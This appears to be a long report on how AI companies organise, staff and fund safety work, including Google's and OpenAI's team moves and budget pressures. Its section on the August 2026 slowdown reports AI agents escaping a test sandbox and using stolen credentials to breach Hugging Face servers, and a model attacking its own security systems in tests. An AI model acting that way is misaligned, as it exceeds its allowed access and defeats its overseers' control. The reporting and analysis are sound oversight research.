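The Indian case shows the plainest mechanism, in which one boss has two conflicting goals. A similar conflict could arise over AI testing. Suppose Google's testers find that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, while their colleagues in global affairs are telling legislators before a vote that voluntary testing is enough. The executive above both groups could delay the result until after the vote, without suppressing it, by asking for a second round of tests or a shorter summary. A communications director might similarly delay a finding about teenagers and chatbots in the week of a product launch. Neither would necessarily feel that they had done anything improper.

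Such conflicts also exist elsewhere in a company. A product manager with a launch date has at least as strong a motive as a lobbyist to play down a bad result. But the product manager usually wants the model to work, and so has a reason to fix some safety faults because they are also quality faults, while a lobbyist gains little from a technical repair that no official will hear about.

Distance from the developers is a separate problem, which would remain even if the executive in charge had good intentions. The promise that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computers deals with part of it. With enough computing power, a tester can run thousands of questions about pathogens through a finished model. But she may not know that the developers added a large set of biology papers to the training data last week, which would be a reason to test pathogens more thoroughly than explosives.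 She would probably have heard about it if she met with the developers every week.

A safety team that works for the general counsel can more easily present its findings as part of legal advice. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose is to get or give such advice, though copying a lawyer on an email is not enough. The privilege does not protect the facts themselves. An opponent in a lawsuit could not demand a privileged memo about a chatbot's failures, but could still ask the engineer under oath what the tests found. Without the memo, though, outsiders may never learn which questions to ask.

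Google has published a review of this kind for its civil rights policies, though not for its AI. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review and released "key, non-privileged observations and recommendations", leaving out anything proprietary, confidential or privileged. That is more than many companies would publish, but readers can't tell whether the omitted findings were trivial or the most serious.

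Privilege matters because a written warning can become costly evidence in a lawsuit. If a tester writes in March that a chatbot encourages suicidal users, and a user dies in June, the family's lawyers will want to show the memo to a jury as proof that the company knew. A cautious general counsel may therefore prefer that the tester report the problem by phone. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. His remark concerned a competition case and doesn't show that Google's safety testers write less down, though they work with the same legal department.

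This habit of keeping warnings out of writing harms safety work more than most work, because safety work depends on records. The people who test the next version need to know what failed in the last one and what the developers tried. A warning given by phone can't help someone who joins the team a year later, and the lack of a record protects the manager who ignored it.

Legal privilege may also help safety work. A tester who knows that a memo will stay confidential may write more frankly. Without privilege, staff may soften their own language, or the company may skip the test, since it cannot be blamed for ignoring a result it does not have. Whether privilege helps or hurts overall probably depends on whether the lawyer passes the full findings to the people who can fix the model.

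### The case for placing safety work there

The best argument for Google's latest move is that the responsibility team would otherwise have ultimately reported to Kavukcuoglu, the executive who most needed the next Gemini to launch. He had taken over DeepMind with a late flagship model and instructions to go faster. The head of global affairs has less at stake in any one release. He also has to face governments and journalists if a release goes wrong, which gives him a reason to want bad news early. The staff who feared for their independence were thinking of interference from lobbyists, and may have underestimated the growing pressure inside the laboratory.

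A team in a corporate department can also reach more of the company. In 2022, the year it joined compliance, Responsible Innovation had 423 trained volunteers in 98 international offices, up from 75 at the end of 2021. It ran its own fairness tests and kept a library of past cases, so a reviewer of a YouTube feature could see what colleagues had decided about Search. A group inside DeepMind would have had less reason to build any of this. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, is also part of legal and corporate affairs.

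Whether the wider reach helps depends on the kind of harm. Testing a model for weapons risks requires early access to it, and the most useful person to talk to is the one who trained it. A chatbot's psychological effects may take months to appear, and they depend on the app, the user's age and how long the conversations last. For studying those effects, user complaints and the experience of trust and safety staff are probably more useful than working closely with the developers. Google moved both kinds of work together, which could have improved the work on psychological effects while making the weapons testing harder.

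Senior access is harder to assess. A general counsel or head of global affairs can quickly explain to the chief executive why a fault might lead to a hearing or a lawsuit. But the department head has this access, not the safety team, and has many other things to raise in the same meeting. The Bard episode suggests that a finding can be lost long before it reaches that meeting.

For years, Anthropic's policy department included the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous action. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune in September 2025 that the team had about 15 people and that Jack Clark, a co-founder, led the department. Anthropic also used the team's findings to tell governments what AI could do. In March 2026, the company combined the team with the groups that study the effects of its Claude models on society and the economy to form the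 Anthropic Institute. Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit, and someone else heads public policy.

Anthropic has put more distance between its testers and its lobbyists in the same year that Google brought the two together. Anthropic's earlier arrangement is still evidence that a policy department need not ruin technical safety work. The company had written rules that tied certain test results to stronger safeguards, so a dangerous finding had consequences whoever managed the tester. It was also far smaller than Google, so a red-teamer in the policy department could more easily know the people training the model. Anthropic's lobbyists often asked for stricter rules on AI, and alarming test results helped their case, so they had a motive to publicize dangers and perhaps to exaggerate them.

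Google has a similar stage at which test results could affect a release. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), published seven months before the move, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, while central experts and other forums review the products built on them. The 90 people now work outside DeepMind, which runs the forum. They may be freer to object than they were as DeepMind employees if some of them still sit on the forum and can withhold approval. But if they only send it a report, the developers can disregard global affairs' advice and release the model.

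## Safety teams that report to the people who build the models

When Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind, members of the team feared losing contact with the developers. OpenAI has kept most of its safety staff in or near its research department, so they had that contact. It still closed three of their teams between May 2024 and early 2026, and it denies a report that it closed a fourth in July 2026.

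### Four teams in three years

Two of the teams defined their purpose in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Team | Work | Leader | Lifespan | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on making AI smarter than people safe | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it; both leaders left |
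| AGI Readiness | Policy research and advice on preparing for AGI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Brundage resigned; his staff joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission, including that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Its seven members joined other teams; Achiam became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro | From late 2023 | In dispute since August 2026 |

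Superalignment was the most purely technical of the four. It had less than four years to work out how to make AI systems that are more capable than people behave as intended, a problem known as alignment. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, so the team began with a powerful advocate. But in November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, then changed his mind and never returned to the office, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. The team never got the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

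Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI, and that only about 16 of them were left by August. He thought people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but if his count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these staff without a layoff.

AGI Readiness was closer to policy. Brundage had joined OpenAI's policy team as a research scientist and later led its policy research, and he said his advice was meant for the executives and the board. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The team's economists went to the new chief economist, and some of its projects went to Mission Alignment.

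Mission Alignment seems to have been even closer to communication. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission. OpenAI's own description, quoted by Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, was more technical and said the team was there to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people with a mission to promote could hardly have continued a research program the size of Superalignment, though Gizmodo took the team for its successor, an easy mistake given the names. The closure of Mission Alignment is therefore weak evidence of how research teams fare.

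OpenAI's Preparedness team had the most direct bearing on releases. It tested whether models could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, persuade people, and act on their own. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Mądry, who had set up the team, to another research job in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all".

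Candela, his successor, left the post in the spring of 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Decisions about which safeguards a model needed went to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee. Yet in February 2026 the company hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. The team's makeup was already unclear before people began to dispute whether it still existed.

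### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also manages research. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who already led the alignment work, became vice-president of research and safety, WIRED reported from an internal memo. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, told staff he was leaving. OpenAI had already folded safety into research once in the previous two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

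Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in the memo that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* singled out this sentence and pointed out that Glaese reports to Chen. Chen's reason is fair, because if models come out more often, testers who wait for a finished version will hold everyone up, and they would do better to work alongside the developers. But Chen is also responsible for that faster pace, and the people who might ask him to slow down now work under him. This is somewhat less worrying because alignment was already Glaese's job.

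Other senior safety staff left at about the same time. Achiam resigned in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also resigned that month, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

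Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject. OpenAI lists the subjects as cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself, and says the people in charge of these subjects all report to Jain, its head of safety. The two sides mostly disagree about whether these staff still form a team. Scandinaro stayed at the company but now works only on AI that improves itself.

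OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That may explain the timing, but the change can't have saved much money, since nobody seems to have lost a job. How much authority the people in charge of each subject have is more important. OpenAI has named the executive they report to but hasn't said whether any of them can stop a release.

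### The argument over embedded staff

The best reason to embed safety staff with the developers is that they learn about plans for a model before it is trained. Suppose developers plan to train a model on thousands of hacking exercises, with rewards for breaking in. An embedded tester who hears of the plan can ask for a sealed test environment before the training starts, which a central team can't do if it only receives the finished model.

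Embedded staff can also share goals with the developers. If the same group is responsible for a model's capabilities and its safety, a tester who finds a dangerous behavior is helping colleagues finish their own work. The ethics staff in the interview studies lacked these shared goals and had to chase product teams for attention. According to The Next Web's article, warnings sent to a central team can end up "filed rather than acted on", and many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

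The main objection is that the shared manager also has to deliver models. Chen may be sincere about safety and still find a tester's doubts less convincing in the week before a launch. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous. This dispute came more than a year before the merger, so pressure from launches predates Glaese's new title.

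A second objection is that specialists in separate teams may miss a danger that only appears when someone combines their results. The cybersecurity staff might find that a model can steal passwords, and the staff who study self-improvement might find that it can design useful training experiments if it has enough computers. Each finding would be worrying but manageable on its own. Together they suggest that the model could use stolen passwords to get the computers it needs to improve itself, which a team that tested for both abilities would probably notice.

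On paper, OpenAI still has people who can see all of its safety work. The specialists report to Jain, and the Safety Advisory Group can compare their findings. A board committee sits above them. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024, when Altman was no longer a member. These bodies could give embedded staff a hearing outside their own management chain, though OpenAI's published rules in 2025 did not name the advisory group's members.

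Having a central safety team does not guarantee that someone is keeping track of a company's safety commitments. A former employee told Obsolete that even under the earlier arrangement, safety procedures had been so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

Companies can combine the two arrangements by having specialists work beside the developers while someone who isn't responsible for a launch collects their findings and decides whether the model is safe enough. That would keep most of the benefits of embedding, but only if the specialists can send their findings to that person without asking their own manager first. OpenAI's committees could work this way, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they do.

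### The August 2026 slowdown

OpenAI had reason to slow down before it tested its next model. In July, it revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

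Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Safety staff who work near the developers are supposed to know a model well enough to avoid this sort of mistake, but they may also come to share the developers' assumptions.

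After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. The company used the time to isolate its systems better and extend its monitoring.

After several days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had not rated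 any earlier model above High, the next level down.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

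OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly. Altman hoped from the start that the extra time would be "not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for a release. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. That restriction probably cost OpenAI some revenue, because it saw sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of income, according to Fortune (2026).

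Several things about the episode favor embedding safety teams with the people who build the models. OpenAI went from a test result to a decision in days, and it could stop training as well as delay the release. Some of the remedies also changed the model itself. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI credited several long-running alignment projects, including changes to how it graded the model in training. A compliance department could only have demanded that others make such changes.

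OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in August also weakens the simplest argument against embedding safety teams, that safety staff under a research chief can never slow a model down. Boaz Barak, one of OpenAI's safety researchers, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

But the embedded staff may not deserve the credit. The framework dates from December 2023, soon after Mądry had set up Preparedness as a separate team. It committed OpenAI in advance to stronger safeguards at a certain level of danger, and in August that commitment took effect. OpenAI has never said who made the decision, so it could have been the testers, Jain, the advisory group or Altman himself. The breach had also made carelessness riskier, because House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic for answers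 about rogue agents, and Britain's regulator was watching.

At Google, the manager of the ethics reviewers worked in compliance and was not responsible for launching products, but she removed her staff's recommendation against releasing Bard. OpenAI's testers worked under people who had models to launch, yet their result still slowed a launch. OpenAI's written threshold seems the most likely explanation for the difference, because the company had already promised to act on such a result. Google's reviewers had given an opinion about Bard's dangers, which a manager could soften.

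A threshold of this kind protects safety work only while the company keeps it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, reasoning that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. During the slowdown, OpenAI announced that it would revise its own framework to cover training as well as releases. The revision could make the rules stricter or remove the one that had just delayed the company by several weeks.

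One of OpenAI's new procedures combines embedding with a rule that doesn't depend on persuasion. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that there is no fault, whereas the ethics staff in the interview studies had to show that a fault was worth a delay. OpenAI has not published how often this procedure has led to a pause.

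### Whether technical staff get a hearing

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job.

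OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders can't judge who was right. But the case shows a drawback of embedding that its supporters rarely mention. Staff who work beside the developers know a lot about unreleased models, which makes them useful to outside investigators but also means that much of what they might disclose is confidential. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, former colleagues of the three may now hesitate to answer METR's questions. The three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that they feared a similar effect on open disagreement inside OpenAI.

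*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the dangers were.

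The warnings have evidently reached the companies' leaders, who sometimes repeat them. Altman has publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on slowing the pace. But staff doubt whether their leaders will act on the warnings when a competitor is about to release something better.

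The companies had not yet ignored the warnings about these models, because the models were still unreleased. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and gave the example of a recent model whose first stage of training it had delayed to improve security.

The article doesn't show how common these fears are. Its sources are anonymous, some may not work at either company, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the fears appear at both companies, which have organized their safety work differently. Anthropic kept its main team for testing dangerous abilities in the policy department until March 2026, while OpenAI kept its testers close to research. If staff at both companies expect commercial pressure to override safety concerns, the reporting line is probably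 not the main cause of their distrust.

Some employees and outside researchers have discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies and never releasing them. A release gate would do little then, with no release to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing, so a safety team that first sees a model just before launch would have been too late to prevent it, whichever department the team belonged to.

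## How budget categories affect safety work

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked in research and was led by a co-founder, but it couldn't get the computing power it asked for. How much a team can spend, and how easily it loses the money, depends on which account pays for it as well as on its place in the company.

### Overhead, product cost and research

A large company usually sets its budget once a year. Executives forecast revenue, decide roughly how much they can spend, and have each department argue for its share.

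Overhead brings in no revenue of its own, so finance staff judge a department like payroll by comparing its cost with last year's and asking whether it could manage with less. A safety team classed as overhead can most easily keep its budget by showing that the company would break a rule without it. The team will find it hard to grow, even if the company has twice as many products to check.

A safety team funded from a product's budget has to help that product make money. Some safety work does this easily. A bank may refuse to buy a chatbot without evidence that it won't leak customers' details, and the staff who run those tests can cite the contract as evidence that their work brings in revenue. Staff who study whether the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier have no such contract to cite, and they may recommend changes that reduce use. A company can also have a central safety team bill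 product teams for its reviews, which gives product managers a reason to request fewer.

Research budgets allow more patience. Executives expect many projects to fail, and they renew funding if there are promising results, such as a discovery or a technique that the next model can use. But a five-year alignment project competes with training runs that may produce a better model in five months, and a research chief who loses faith in the project can end it without proving that it failed.

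Similar categories appear in published accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports research and development separately from general and administrative expenses, which include pay for legal staff. Investors in a technology company tend to welcome growth in research spending and dislike growth in administrative spending. When Google moved its responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the team's salaries may have moved from research to administrative expenses, unless DeepMind kept paying them.

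### Why prevented harm leaves no entry

A company's accounts mostly record things that have happened. They include a tester's salary and, if a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice and the company settles the lawsuit, the settlement. But if the tester finds the fault first and an engineer fixes it, there is no lawsuit, and the only entries are the two salaries.

US accounting rules require a company to record some losses in advance, such as the expected cost of a lawsuit, once they are probable and the company can estimate them. A 4% chance of a disaster is far from probable, so neither that risk nor the benefit of work that reduces it to 1% appears in the accounts.

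Other kinds of prevention have the same problem but better statistics. Insurers know how often warehouses burn down, so a warehouse owner can estimate what sprinklers save and may pay a lower premium for installing them. Trust and safety staff can count the scam accounts they close. A catastrophic-risk team has little data because severe AI incidents are rare and the models change every few months.

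The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* presents a survey by the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. The most common difficulty in reporting on AI governance to superiors was a lack of tangible metrics, which 61% of respondents named.

### An invented example

The company and all the figures in this example are invented. The company pays $12 million a year for a safety team of 30. Without the team, it would have a 4% chance each year of an incident costing $500 million in damages, fines and lost customers. The team reduces that chance to 1%. On average, this saves 3% of $500 million, or $15 million a year, which is $3 million more than the team costs.

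The team's record will hardly show this. With the team, the chance of ten years without an incident is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Without it, the chance is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. Suppose an executive starts by thinking it equally likely that the team works as described and that it does nothing. After ten years without an incident, she should be only 58% sure that it works. She would need about 96 years without an incident to be 95% sure.

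A single incident would be stronger evidence. An incident is four times as likely if the team does nothing, so one in the first year should reduce her confidence that the team works as described from 50% to 20%. But even a team that works as described has a 10% chance of at least one incident in ten years.

She also has reason to doubt the 1% estimate, which probably came from the team itself. If the team reduced the chance only to 2%, it would save $10 million a year but cost $12 million. Nobody could tell from a few years of data whether the true chance was 1% or 2%. But the $500 million covers only what the company pays. If most of the harm falls on people who never sue, the team may be worth far more to the public than to its employer.

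Suppose that sales fall short of expectations and the chief financial officer cuts all overhead by 20%. A uniform cut seems fair and saves executives from arguing over every department. The safety team loses $2.4 million, or six people. The table is based on the assumption that each person contributes equally to reducing the risk.

| | No team | 24 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the team | $0 | $9.6 million | $12 million |
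| Yearly chance of an incident | 4% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss from incidents | $20 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| Team cost plus expected loss | $20 million | $17.6 million | $17 million |
| Chance of ten years without an incident | 66% | 85% | 90% |

The cut saves $2.4 million but raises the expected loss by $3 million, so it leaves the company $600,000 a year worse off on average. Only the saving appears in the accounts. There is a 98.4% chance that nothing goes wrong in the following year, so the cut will almost certainly look like a success, and the chief financial officer may well repeat it.

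In practice people don't contribute equally. The team may have to stop testing for biological weapons if the six include its only two biologists, but the cut may be sensible if they are the six least useful people. A uniform cut leaves the choice of whom to cut to the team's manager, who at least knows the work, but its size doesn't depend on whether the team was too big or too small.

The argument changes if a law requires some of the work. Suppose the company can't legally sell a model without certain tests, and 18 of the 30 people run them. Their $7.2 million now pays for permission to sell the product, so the chief financial officer can approve it without believing anyone's estimate of the risk. But the 20% cut still applies to the whole team, and all six people will probably come from the other 12, so the group that looks for dangers the law doesn't cover would lose half its staff.

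Legal duties don't fully protect a budget either, although some industries' rules also require companies to fund the work properly. Laws have required companies to protect privacy for years. Yet the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five, according to a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in technology audit, security and privacy. In the survey, 43% called their privacy budget underfunded, and half expected a cut within a year, even though 56% thought their board gave privacy adequate priority.

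### Computing power as a second budget

Technical safety researchers need computing time as well as salaries. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, a researcher may have to train several versions of the model and compare them. If the method is meant for very capable models, a cheaper experiment on a small model may not show whether it works on them.

A company has only so many chips at any one time, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily give alignment researchers the computing power they need. While they use a cluster, the company can't use it to train its next product or answer paying customers. Ethics staff who interview users or review product plans hardly have this problem. A company can therefore keep all its alignment researchers on the payroll and still prevent much of their work by not giving them enough time on its chips.

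Computing power for research is also separate from the computing power that runs safeguards. OpenAI's spending on monitoring its models, for example, doesn't necessarily support research on future ones.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to this (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*).

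One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the promised 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the chips arriving in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still kept its promise. But it disbanded the team after ten months, so the team could never have received the rest.

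The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew to five times that amount, the promised share would be only 4% of the new total.

OpenAI did not set aside the promised share of compute. The Superalignment team got its chips through the company's regular allocation, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Both were senior technical executives, so the refusals came from people who understood the team's work.

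Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever's vote against Altman in November 2023. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, could not get the company to deliver what it had publicly promised.

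The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a less capable model controlled a more capable one. A source said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike made the same complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their shares in OpenAI if they criticized it. They gave no exact figure for what the team received. But Leike supported the main point in a post under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

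Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike. They said the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about how to make much later models safe. There is a good scientific case for this, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn from a theory. Such testing is also the easiest safety work to fund, because a company needs test results for its next launch but can wait for a theory of superintelligence.

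OpenAI has since described a much larger commitment, though not for its own safety teams, which still depend on the company's budget. In its answers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the institute grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI cited $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. The money is for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. OpenAI did not say there how the money would be divided between the two areas, so the share for AI safety could be large or small. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year.

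### What companies spend and which department is responsible

The best spending figures come from companies in many industries, most of which use AI rather than build the most advanced models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 McKinsey survey that asked business leaders how much they expected to invest in responsible AI, which covered specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Most organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to spend under $5 million. Among those with at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million, and 22% expected to spend at least $50 million. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is about a sixth of 1%.

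In the same survey, 48% named a lack of resources or money as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while only 14% named a lack of executive support. Respondents to ISACA's privacy survey likewise said their boards approved of privacy work but would not increase its funding.

The IAPP's figures are much lower. Its spring 2024 survey had about 670 respondents. In most departments that led AI governance, the majority of budgets were under $100,000.

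| Department in charge of AI governance | Share of organizations | Budget under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% |
| IT | 17% | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 61% |
| Security | 5% | 71% |

Data governance stands out, with about a fifth of its budgets between $1 million and $4.9 million. Ethics and compliance departments seem to have budgets about as large as those of legal departments, but they belong to much bigger organizations, averaging about 43,000 employees compared with 18,000, so they may be worse funded for their size. The ethics group includes only about 40 organizations, which is too few to be sure.

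Very few organizations put product development in charge of AI governance, but 36% of those that did were recruiting AI governance staff, compared with 8% overall. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* suggests that these may be companies whose main business is AI. The gap would also fit the idea that work attached to a product is easier to pay for, though the report's explanation is simpler.

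Overall, 64% of respondents thought their AI governance budget was insufficient and 18% thought it was sufficient. Most people who run a department would like more money, so the 64% is not strong evidence of neglect. The amounts are more informative, because organizations expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year and $100,000 would hardly pay for one. Other budgets must be covering most of the salaries, and many of these people probably do the work alongside another job, as the volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study did. AI governance could lose staff without a budget cut if their main departments need them back.

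The two surveys also differ on who is in charge. McKinsey's respondents most often named information security (21%), followed by risk and compliance (19%) and dedicated AI governance roles (17%). Only 6% named legal and 5% internal audit or ethics. Part of the difference arises because McKinsey counted privacy under information security. The IAPP also recruits many of its members from privacy departments, and they may be more likely to work where privacy staff are in charge. Neither survey shows how often one department runs the work while another pays for it.

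More recent figures are hard to find. The IAPP surveyed more than 600 people between April and June 2025, but its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) leaves team sizes and budgets to later publications. For comparison, IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* put the median privacy budget at $375,000, unchanged for a third year. Privacy is an older field with more laws, and AI governance budgets may reach a similar level as AI laws take effect.

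### How many people do the work

The companies that build the most advanced models disclose even less. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked them roughly how many full-time technical staff were on each of their safety research teams. It told them to count each person only once and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people in a center that works on immediate product safety.

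OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, but none of them gave numbers. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. The companies had time to prepare an answer, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) had asked the same question in its survey a year earlier.

Companies may have reasons to keep their numbers on safety work private. A detailed count would show competitors where a company is investing. It might also mislead, because an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value. A company could include her to make its total look better, even though a stricter count would leave her out. Still, if a company published its definition along with its number, readers could at least follow the changes from year to year.

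Outsiders have to estimate how many people work on AI safety. Parmy Olson's opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggested that everyone doing this work at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She called it a rough estimate. Google's responsibility team alone had about 90 members when it moved in 2026, and Superalignment had about 25 when OpenAI closed it. These teams did different work, so adding up such figures wouldn't give a reliable industry total. The institute asked only about staff, so even a full answer would not have shown how much computing power they had.

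## Which teams were cut in layoffs and reorganizations

Between September 2022 and November 2023, four companies closed five teams that worked on ethics or responsible AI. Meta closed two, and Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon's livestreaming site Twitch closed one each. Many of the people on these teams kept a job elsewhere in their company, though news reports often grouped the closures with the mass layoffs of those years. The table adds two later cases and leaves out OpenAI's closed teams and Google's transfers.

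| Team | Date | Size | Department | Stated reason | What became of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
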